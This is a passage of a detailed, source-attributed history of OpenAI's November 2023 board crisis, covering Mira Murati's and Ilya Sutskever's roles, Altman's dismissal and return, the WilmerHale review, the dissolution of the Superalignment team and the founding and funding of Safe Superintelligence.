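Murati also spoke to directors herself, but accounts differ over who started the conversation. Announcing a New York Times story in March 2024, Isaac (2024) wrote that she "approached the board with concerns" about Altman's leadership in the weeks before his dismissal. Murati replied the same day in a note to OpenAI's staff. In extracts printed by the newsletter Ben's Bites, she said that individual directors had "reached out directly to me for feedback about Sam", and that she had given them only "feedback Sam already knew". She denied that this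 meant she was "responsible for or supported the old board's actions". She blamed the story on former directors who wanted to make her a scapegoat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024).

Her version of how the contact began is plausible, because directors who had heard Sutskever's complaints and wanted screenshots to support them would naturally ask another senior executive too. Toner testified that two members of Altman's inner management team "raised" concerns to the board, but they could have done so when asked. Neither woman's sworn testimony, as reported, settles how the contact began.

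Her claim that Altman already knew all her feedback is harder to accept. It may be true of what she told Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, because she had been complaining to Altman since 2022. But Sutskever was also a director, and he was building a case against Altman. She gave him much more than feedback, including Altman's private texts with Brockman and a secondhand story about why Altman left Y Combinator. Her claim holds only if it excludes that material. Staff who read her note in March 2024 would not have guessed that the case existed or that she had supplied most of its exhibits.

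In March 2024, when Murati still worked for Altman and had reason to be discreet, she told staff that the two had a "strong and productive" partnership. In her deposition, after she had left OpenAI, she said his failings had continued after his return. Her sworn account is more credible on this point because by then she no longer depended on him for her job.

Murati had no vote on the dismissal, but Toner testified that the directors' conversations with her were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". Fortune (2024) noted a New York Times report that the board "in part seized upon" her criticism, and Reece (2025) quoted a passage from Hagey's book that credits her with "some of the most detailed evidence" of Altman's failings. Toner had reason to spread the responsibility, since the dismissal failed and she lost her seat over it. But Sutskever's testimony about the screenshots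 also suggests that Murati's part was significant, and he had no obvious motive to exaggerate it. The Decoder reported that the directors also feared that executives like Murati and Sutskever would leave because of Altman's behaviour and that other staff would follow. Given that fear, a complaint from Murati was also a warning that she might leave.

### Whether she wanted him dismissed

Sutskever's testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time" is the strongest evidence that she wanted more than better management. Reuters quotes the phrase but does not report what she said in those discussions. She may have urged him on, listened, or argued for another solution. But he hid his plans from almost everyone because he feared what Altman would do, and he is unlikely to have kept confiding for months in someone who firmly opposed them. Fortune (2025) also mentions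 reports that both of them had questioned Altman's suitability for the job, a stronger criticism than anything quoted from her 2022 document.

Murati, however, testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed directors for a fuller justification for removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said she supported his return because OpenAI was close to falling apart without him. That was a judgement about the company in the days after the dismissal, so it is weak evidence of what she had hoped for in October. She also complained that the board's process was neither transparent nor trustworthy, but someone willing to accept an orderly change of chief executive could have made the same complaint.

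The evidence that Murati wanted Altman to change is good, and most of it is in her own words from 2022. It is also fairly clear that she later helped Sutskever, who wanted Altman dismissed, and that she knew he was considering it. No document or testimony reported from the trial shows her asking for the dismissal or agreeing to it beforehand. Most likely, she had come to see Altman's removal as a real possibility and was willing to supply the evidence for it without committing herself to the result. The directors seem to have taken her help as a commitment. Hagey wrote that they "had banked on Murati calming employees" while they looked for a new chief executive.

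## The firing, Murati's interim term and Altman's return

### Thursday and Friday: the vote and the announcement

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever, who were counting on Murati, made their decision on Thursday 16 November 2023. According to Field, they signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named her interim chief executive. As a majority of the board, they could act by written consent without telling Altman or Brockman.

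Murati apparently learned of the decision that evening, according to a post Brockman wrote on X the next day. He added that, as far as he knew, the other senior managers heard only after Altman did. It is less clear what Murati agreed to. Toner testified that Murati told the board she did not want to serve unless the directors could "legitimize" the decision. If she said this on Thursday, the directors appointed her knowing that her acceptance was conditional, but she may have said it over the weekend, when she already held the job.

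At about noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Grand Prix. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever told him the board had dismissed him. Altman later testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. According to Lopatto and Field's courtroom notes, he warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. Sutskever then called Brockman, who lost his board seat but could stay on as president.

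The blog post gave the same reason Altman had heard on the call. It said that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he "was not consistently candid in his communications", and that the board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI.

The directors had specific incidents in mind but published none of them. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath reproduces a passage from McCauley's deposition in which she agreed to a list of six. One was Altman's failure to tell the board about a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without a joint safety board review. Without any examples to judge, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had probably never met.

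Sutskever has since criticised how the board handled the firing. He called the process rushed and his colleagues inexperienced, and told the jury that they had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. WIRED does not specify the advice, so it is unclear whether the lawyers or the directors came up with the idea of giving no examples.

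Sutskever defended the dismissal at a staff meeting that day and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Brockman resigned within hours. The researchers Aleksander Mądry, Szymon Sidor and Jakub Pachocki, the colleague Altman had supposedly set against Sutskever, also resigned.

Sutskever had not expected the staff to revolt. Hagey's Wall Street Journal article reported that he had expected them to cheer. He denied this in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He had worked at OpenAI for eight years and was the only one of the four directors with a job there, so the others had good reason to rely on his sense of the staff. He recalled seeing McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met, and said that she and Toner had "some familiarity" with the company's operations. If all four expected indifference, that would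 explain why they had prepared so little for a revolt.

### Murati in charge

Murati ran the company as interim chief executive from Friday afternoon. She could hire people, speak to staff and deal with Microsoft. But she still had no seat on the board, so she could not reverse Altman's dismissal, and the directors could replace her as easily as they had replaced him.

As interim CEO, Murati used her power to hire to oppose the directors' decision to fire Altman, though only they could make him CEO again. Over the weekend she talked with D'Angelo about bringing back Altman and Brockman, and by Sunday night she and Altman were both writing as though she had already rehired him. Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew, and she said yes.

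Murati testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Robertson and colleagues recorded her saying that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". By Sunday night the directors had given her some explanation, and she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She already knew many of those reasons because she had supplied much of the evidence for them.

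Murati's remaining objection must therefore have been that the reasons were not good enough, or that the directors would not give them to anyone else. Such secrecy would have been a serious practical problem for whoever had to keep the company together. Employees knew even less about the reasons than Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour, and he called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", WIRED reported.

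Toner thought Murati could have solved much of this problem herself, but was waiting to see how the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had mattered.

Toner was not neutral, but she was right about Murati's position. If Murati, the chief technology officer, had told staff that she too had found Altman untruthful, the board's accusation would have had the support of someone they knew and worked with. But she would also have become the public face of a decision she had not made, over which senior colleagues were already resigning. She may reasonably have thought that the directors should defend it first. From Friday to Sunday, neither she nor the directors told staff what Altman had done.

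### Toner's remark about the mission

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives met the directors and told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

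The remark follows from OpenAI's structure, though it sounds reckless coming from a director. The directors were responsible for the charity's mission, and the company was only a means to it. If they believed the company was making a bad outcome more likely, they would have had no duty to preserve it. Sutskever accepted this principle. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

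But Toner's answer was a disastrous reply to worried executives. They had come to warn the directors about what would happen, and her answer gave them no reason to think the warning would change anything. Murati evidently concluded that it would not. On Sunday night she told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi".

That text is Murati's summary of what the directors thought, written in the middle of a crisis to the man they had dismissed. If it is accurate, the directors gave her a much larger reason than they gave the public. In the announcement they complained about Altman's candour with the board, but according to the text they did not want him in control of AGI. The two reasons are consistent if the directors thought nobody could safely oversee someone who was not candid with the board, but staff who read the announcement had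 no way to know that.

### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

Sutskever testified that on a call on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other board members about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". He didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. According to press reports from 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to negotiate such a deal, which would suggest that OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic first.

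A second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever recalled that they were excited about the idea but raised practical difficulties that kept the proposal from going further. He did not know what the difficulties were. He said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly" and confirmed at the trial that they had taken place, Reuters reported.

Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive, though he could not say definitely that anyone had argued for it. Toner has disputed his recollection on X, according to the newsletter The New Guard.

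OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy seemed to be looking for a motive behind the directors' interest in a merger with Anthropic. Shortly before she raised the merger, she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of it. The association is weak evidence of a motive in any case, because the directors had an obvious reason to consider a merger. They had lost their chief executive and president and were losing researchers, while Anthropic had a working leadership team and founders who came from OpenAI.

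When Eddy asked Sutskever why he opposed the merger, he said, "I just didn't want to." His history with Amodei may have been part of the reason, since he had once opposed Amodei's effort to run all of OpenAI's research. His next actions suggest a simpler explanation. He had voted to change OpenAI's leader, but the merger his fellow directors were considering by the weekend would have ended OpenAI as a separate company.

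### Sunday: Shear replaces Murati

Altman, meanwhile, was trying to get his job back. He testified that people were quitting and he was "in this like fog of war", but he was soon discussing his return with directors by phone. The New Yorker later reported that the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, helped him, and that he insisted several times that every director who had supported his removal should resign. The Verge reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to step down and let him return, but they missed a deadline to do so.

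On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap pressed for a new board. D'Angelo was looking for a compromise. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on "a configuration". Altman and Nadella told D'Angelo that his version did not work and that they would have to start on a "plan b".

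Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, starting early that evening. She was in touch with the directors and he was shut out, so he asked her, "can you indicate directionally good or bad?" and added that Nadella and others were anxious. She replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." The exchange became a joke online when it came out at the trial, Fortune (2026) reported. It also shows that Murati, the board's interim chief executive, was telling the man the board had dismissed how its deliberations were going.

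Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati said the directors did not want him there. He offered to "just walk away" if that would help. He could not understand why the directors had spent the weekend saying they wanted him back. Murati told him they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her. She wrote that the "new guy" was "rando twitch guy". She hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

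Field places the "directionally" exchange at around 2.30 on Monday morning. It was probably still Sunday evening in San Francisco, because Murati was describing the appointment of a new chief executive before the directors made it that Sunday. If the time was recorded in Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of California, the exchange took place at about 6.30 pm.

The new chief executive was Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch and later founded an AI company. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, had reportedly already turned the directors down. In a statement that Sunday, the board said it stood by its decision as the "only path" to defending OpenAI's mission and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name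 on the statement.

Murati had led OpenAI for about two and a half days. In the testimony reported so far, the directors have not explained under oath why they replaced her, but her attempt to reverse their decision to fire Altman would have been reason enough. Replacing her created a worse problem with the staff. On Friday, most of them could tell themselves that a colleague they knew was running the company. On Sunday night they learned that the directors had replaced her too, with an outsider, and dozens announced that they were resigning.

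Shear promised to investigate how Altman came to be dismissed, and said the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. This was meant to be reassuring, but it also ruled out the explanation the board could have defended most easily, since OpenAI was founded to make AI safe.

### Monday: the employees' letter

Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team, with Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry. By Monday morning, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) described Altman and Brockman as Microsoft employees. Nadella also offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff.

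In their letter, the employees threatened to take up that offer and join the Microsoft team unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. By one count, 745 of about 770 employees signed, and Field puts the final number above 750. The signatories objected mainly to how the directors had acted. They wrote that the process had "jeopardized all of this work" and that the directors had again acted against the company's interests by replacing Murati within two days.

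Murati's name was first among the letter's signatures. The colleagues who signed below her almost certainly did not know that she had supplied most of the screenshots behind the case against Altman, or that, by Toner's account, she had been unwilling to serve as interim chief executive on the directors' terms. Her complaint about the process was consistent with what she later said under oath, but the letter presented her as another person the directors had wronged, which was at best incomplete.

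The letter was also less spontaneous than it looked, because Altman and Murati were discussing when to use it before the directors received it. On Sunday night Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter". Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" Murati replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had "signed our petition". These exchanges don't show that the signatures were insincere, and no executive can make 700 people threaten to quit against their will.

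### Why Sutskever changed sides

On Monday, Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, had never meant to harm OpenAI, and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he was also threatening to quit unless the board, which still included him, resigned.

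Sutskever never withdrew what he had said about Altman. When Musk's lawyers asked in his deposition why he had stopped supporting the dismissal, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", in the passage Heath reproduces. He gave the jury the same explanation with more feeling, saying that he had put his life into OpenAI "and I didn't want it to be destroyed".

He also used the phrase "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate throw at the end of a game. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* applies it to his call for Altman's return, while Wang reports that he described the whole situation that way. Observer's reading is more natural because by Monday Sutskever had few other ways to save the company. On Friday he had thought the staff would hardly mind the dismissal, so it cannot have felt like a last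 resort.

A less flattering explanation for Sutskever's reversal is money. According to texts shown in the case, his vested shares in OpenAI were worth about $4 billion that month, and they would have been worth little if everyone had left for Microsoft. Steven Molo asked him whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had been worried about losing them, and he answered, "I was not concerned." He might have said that even if he had been, but his vote gives some reason to believe him. He already owned the shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he would probably not have voted that way if protecting them had been his main concern.

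Sutskever and Murati signed the same letter, but their reversals had different causes. Murati had never publicly backed Altman's dismissal and was working against it within two days. Sutskever had wanted it for at least a year and gave it up when he saw that it threatened OpenAI's survival. Until that weekend, he had not thought he would have to choose between removing Altman and preserving the company.

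With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. Even after Sutskever signed the letter, the three independent directors were still a majority and could legally have stayed.

### What made the directors give way

The directors could keep their seats, but they would soon have no company to run if the staff carried out their threat to leave. The threat was credible because the staff had jobs to go to and Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's technology.

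Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so for many staff this was a rare chance to sell theirs. The firing put the sale in doubt, and Altman's return was the most likely way to save it. The sale went ahead after he came back.

It is hard to say how much of the letter's support came from this. Employees who admired Altman, wanted to sell their shares or were appalled by the directors all had reason to sign. Some may also have signed out of fear, since Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The number of signatures therefore shows that staff wanted the crisis to end with Altman in charge, but it is poor evidence of what they thought of the accusations, which they had not seen.

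Microsoft had strong reasons of its own to want Altman back at OpenAI. It could have hired all of OpenAI's employees, but that would have been a very expensive way to keep what it already had. Lightcap estimated in a text to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. That was roughly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in the company.

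Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI while making contingency plans to hire its staff. Microsoft did much more than wait for the directors to decide, though his denial may be literally true. Nadella had joined Altman in rejecting D'Angelo's compromise. He and his colleagues also discussed 14 possible directors for the board that would follow Altman's return and vetoed at least two of them, according to WIRED. One of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described all this as making suggestions, but they would have been difficult to refuse because Microsoft was offering jobs to OpenAI's entire staff.

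Murati understood how much this depended on Microsoft, so on Monday morning she asked Nadella to publicly support the whole OpenAI team. Her priority was now to make sure "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a few months old.

Altman testified that Microsoft had tempted him with pure research and an easier life, but that he went back to OpenAI because he cared about the mission and the people. He said he had been watching OpenAI "be destroyed", the same word Sutskever used. He was in a stronger position to hold out than the directors were, because he had a job at Microsoft if the talks failed and most of his former staff had promised to follow him.

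### The terms of Altman's return

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, and by the next day Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

Altman did not get everything he asked for. He had wanted all the directors who dismissed him to leave, but D'Angelo stayed. During the talks his side had also wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing, but he accepted an internal investigation into his conduct instead. Neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat.

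These concessions mattered only if the new directors were willing to stand up to Altman. McCauley testified that she had doubts about Taylor. Altman had proposed him for the board before the crisis, and she recalled that Taylor himself may have told D'Angelo, who interviewed him, that his long acquaintance with Altman could be a conflict. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

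## From Altman's return to the two resignations

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation that Altman had accepted as a condition of his return. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal as chief executive and his and Brockman's removal from the board. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives and others. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024 and published a short summary.

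WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors had led to the dismissal. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning any of the important people outside the board, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever's later admission that he had not checked Murati's stories with the people involved supports that criticism.

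WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had accurately stated their reasons for dismissing Altman in their 17 November announcement, where they accused him of not being consistently candid. In its summary, OpenAI did not say whether he had in fact misled them.

According to the summary, the directors did not dismiss Altman over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its AI development, its finances, or his statements to investors, customers or business partners. That list does not include his statements to the board, which the directors had complained about. The finding on safety is harder to reconcile with McCauley's testimony, since one of the incidents she agreed had happened was a GPT-4 test that went ahead without a joint safety review. WilmerHale may have treated that incident as a matter of trust because the directors' complaint was that Altman had not told them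 about it. But directors who don't work at a company depend on its chief executive to tell them about safety problems, so trust and safety are difficult to separate.

Taylor defended the former directors, telling reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). He also announced that the sitting directors unanimously considered Altman and Brockman the right leaders for OpenAI. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman four months earlier, presumably agreed. Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors, and OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for staff to report wrongdoing.

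OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full findings, so outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers dealt with particular accusations. The New Yorker later reported that Altman remembered the new directors receiving oral briefings, but someone else involved disputed this. A contributor to *An OA update*, an online forum discussion from March 2024, had heard that the investigators offered witnesses no confidentiality and looked only at the firing. This account is secondhand and anonymous, and OpenAI's summary suggests a broader review because it mentions "additional issues" that the lawyers identified themselves. If witnesses were not offered confidentiality, employees who still worked for Altman had good reason to say little.

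Toner and McCauley rejected the new board's judgement of Altman in an article for The Economist in May 2024. According to Business Insider, they stood by the dismissal and cited senior leaders who had told them that Altman created a "toxic culture of lying" and behaved in ways that could be "characterized as psychological abuse". They argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and needed outside regulation. In interviews that month, Toner added that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

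Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims. They cited WilmerHale's finding on safety and wrote that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for eight months, which made it seem less serious that the board had not known about its launch.

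Their experience of Altman is evidence, but it covers the months after a board had fired him over his candour with it, when he had strong reason to be careful with the next one. They also found him "consistently collegial with his management team", but Murati, a senior member of that team, later testified that the problems she had complained about continued after his return.

### Sutskever's absence

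Altman wrote warmly about Sutskever in his first message to staff after the crisis, which OpenAI published. He said he had "zero ill will" towards him and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI. But Altman did not include Sutskever when he listed 17 members of the leadership team by first name. He made research and safety his first priority and said he would work on it with Murati.

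Sutskever remained an employee for almost six months but was not seen at the office. Goldman (2024) recalled in Fortune that he "seemed to disappear" and that many people wondered whether OpenAI had forced him out. According to some reports, he was leading the Superalignment team remotely. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who denied this. They said he had no access to its work and played no part in directing it after Thanksgiving, which fell the day after Altman's return.

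It is unclear whether OpenAI shut Sutskever out or he chose to stay away. Either way, months before he resigned, he had lost his vote on the board and no longer directed his team day to day.

### Two departures in one week

Sutskever announced his resignation on X in mid-May 2024. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati, and that he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Six months earlier, he had sent the independent directors memos criticizing Altman and Brockman, and Murati had supplied most of his screenshots.

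Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned within hours. On 15 May he posted only the words "I resigned", but that Friday he explained why. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point". He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

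Leike's public complaints about OpenAI were different from those Sutskever had made to the directors. Leike objected to what OpenAI spent its money and attention on, and did not accuse Altman of lying. Sutskever had complained mainly about Altman's honesty and his treatment of executives. Sutskever may well have agreed with Leike about priorities, especially since they ran the team together, but he gave no sign of it in his farewell.

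OpenAI's exit terms are one possible explanation for his silence. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or lose their vested shares, and that OpenAI could also take back the shares of anyone who broke the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher who left in April, chose to give up his shares so he could speak freely, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever also held a large stake that he could have lost.

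But the exit terms can only partly explain why Sutskever did not publicly criticise Altman. After the news site Vox exposed the terms that month, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing its paperwork. He also said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Sutskever still did not criticise him publicly until he had to answer questions under oath, almost a year and a half after leaving OpenAI.

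Even then, Sutskever did not give Altman as his reason for leaving. When Molo asked why he left, he said he "had a big new vision" and that a new company seemed a better place for it. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* connects his departure to tension and lost trust. That is a reasonable guess, but he did not make the connection himself, and Molo moved on to Sutskever's shares without asking for more.

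Sutskever's answer, that he left to pursue a new idea, is believable because he founded Safe Superintelligence a month after resigning. But it doesn't explain why the idea wouldn't have suited OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist and had helped choose the research. By May 2024 he had little chance of pursuing a big new idea there, because the board crisis had left him without a team to direct or much influence over the budget. The crisis therefore probably contributed to his departure, even if he left mainly for the idea.

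### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that same week and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other research groups. The team had lasted ten months of the four years OpenAI had given it to find a way to control superintelligence.

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing power, mainly time on the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

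The promise was so vague that it is hard to judge whether OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. If OpenAI meant 5 percent a year, it owed the team only about 4 percent by the time the team closed, so falling far short of 20 percent would not by itself have broken the promise. The share was also of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips.

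The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI had stopped giving the team priority. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra in between. Kahn's sources said the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. But one source said the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

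Kahn's sources disagreed about how much the board crisis contributed to the team's shortage of computing power. Five said the problems grew worse after the crisis, and the sources explained that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another said the team had been short of it from the start. Together, these accounts suggest that the crisis worsened an existing problem.

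Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team when its requests had failed, but Kahn's sources said that Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn. Murati had been concerned enough about safety in 2023 to insist, by her own account, that a model go through the deployment safety board. But such a check takes far less computing power than research on systems that do not yet exist, and as chief technology officer she had to weigh that research against the needs of OpenAI's products. If the sources are right, Murati helped to deny resources to the team Sutskever founded and was partly responsible for the shortage that Leike complained about, even though she had been Sutskever's closest ally in the case against Altman.

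Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post, thanking him and saying OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. But they emphasized rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", which in practice meant learning from the models OpenAI was developing and spending less effort on theories of how to control much more powerful ones. There is a serious case for this approach, because researchers can measure what a current model does and can only guess about a future one. But OpenAI had created the Superalignment team because it thought current methods would fail on superintelligence, and Altman and Brockman did not explain in the post what had changed.

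More safety researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight more who had left by late August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. They may have left for different reasons, and few were as blunt as Kokotajlo, who told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

### Murati's last ten months

Murati became chief technology officer again when Altman returned. In his message to staff, he thanked her for serving the company "selflessly" and wrote that "OpenAI would not be OpenAI without her".

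The New York Times reported Murati's part in the crisis in March 2024, as WilmerHale was finishing its review. *An OA update* summarises the newspaper as reporting that she had written Altman a memo about his behaviour and complained to the board, and that she and Sutskever had threatened to leave. Murati told staff that she had only answered the directors' questions, had not supported their actions, and had a strong partnership with Altman. Soon afterwards the board declared its full confidence in Altman, so she was working for a chief executive whose position was much safer than when she had complained about him.

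She stayed for another six months. In September 2024 she announced that she was leaving to do her "own exploration". McGrew, by then chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced soon after that they were leaving too. With Sutskever already gone, OpenAI had lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer in under five months.

Murati did not describe her departure as a protest, though three senior departures so close together looked like one. Her stated reason was even less specific than Sutskever's, since she did not say what she wanted to explore. She launched Thinking Machines Lab five months later, so she may already have had a company in mind when she left.

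Murati had less reason than Sutskever to fear OpenAI's exit terms, because Altman had promised four months before she left that he would change them. But she had other reasons to be discreet. Criticising Altman would have contradicted what she had told staff in March, and a public quarrel with her former employer would not have helped her recruit researchers or raise money.

In a deposition shown to the jury in May 2026, Murati said that Altman had undermined her and that she believed he had given her a false account of legal advice about a safety review. She had not said either publicly before, including when she left OpenAI. In the reported testimony, she did not say whether his conduct was why she left.

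## Safe Superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the project he had called "very personally meaningful", on 19 June 2024, about a month after he resigned from OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). SSI has since raised about $8 billion and has released no model, product or research paper. Much of what outsiders know about its research comes from a single podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025.

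### One goal and one product

The founders explained their plan in a statement of just over 200 words that called SSI "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab, with one goal and one product". This meant that SSI would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. OpenAI and its rivals release one model after another and use the income and attention from each to help pay for the next.

The founders promised to avoid "product cycles". A company with customers has to fix its product, sell it and match competitors' releases, so researchers who might have studied how to control a future system end up improving the current one. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever promising that SSI would be insulated from the pressures of running a complicated product and competing in a "rat race".

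The founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and they treated the two as engineering problems for one team to solve together. They did not explain how to measure whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if it fell behind.

Sutskever told Bloomberg at the time that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in "trust and safety", the usual name for teams that deal with abuse on websites. Nuclear engineers worry most about rare, irreversible disasters. GZERO Media asked whether an AI that perpetuated racial bias or made things up would still be safe. By Sutskever's definition it could be, as long as it did nothing catastrophic. That priority is defensible for a lab that expects to build something far more capable than people, but the two kinds of safety overlap, because developers don't fully control a model that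 makes things up.

The nuclear comparison also points to a weakness in SSI's plan, because nuclear operators have to satisfy outside inspectors and SSI has published nothing about its systems that an outsider could inspect. Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing some safety work while keeping the main research private, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. SSI has not yet published any safety work. It can fairly reply that a lab with no users exposes the public to little risk, but that defence will no longer apply once it releases something, which is when people will most need to know whether the safety work succeeded.

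The other objection is that investors eventually want their money back. The founders wrote that their investors and business model were "aligned" with the goal. Gross told Reuters in September 2024 that SSI wanted backers who would accept a couple of years of research before it brought anything to market. When Patel asked 14 months later how the company would make money, Sutskever replied that it was concentrating on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". He may well be right that a working superintelligence would attract customers, but it is harder to know what investors will do if the research takes much longer than a couple of years, and he had no specific answer.

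### $3 billion, and an offer from Meta

On 4 September 2024, SSI announced that it had raised $1 billion (*Updates*, 2025). The money came from the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel, and from NFDG, an investment partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. Gross was SSI's chief executive at the time, so he was on both sides of that investment.

The first round valued SSI at $5 billion. By February 2025 Sutskever was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion, according to Nolan's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (2025). That April the investment firm Greenoaks led a $2 billion round at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the timeline in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

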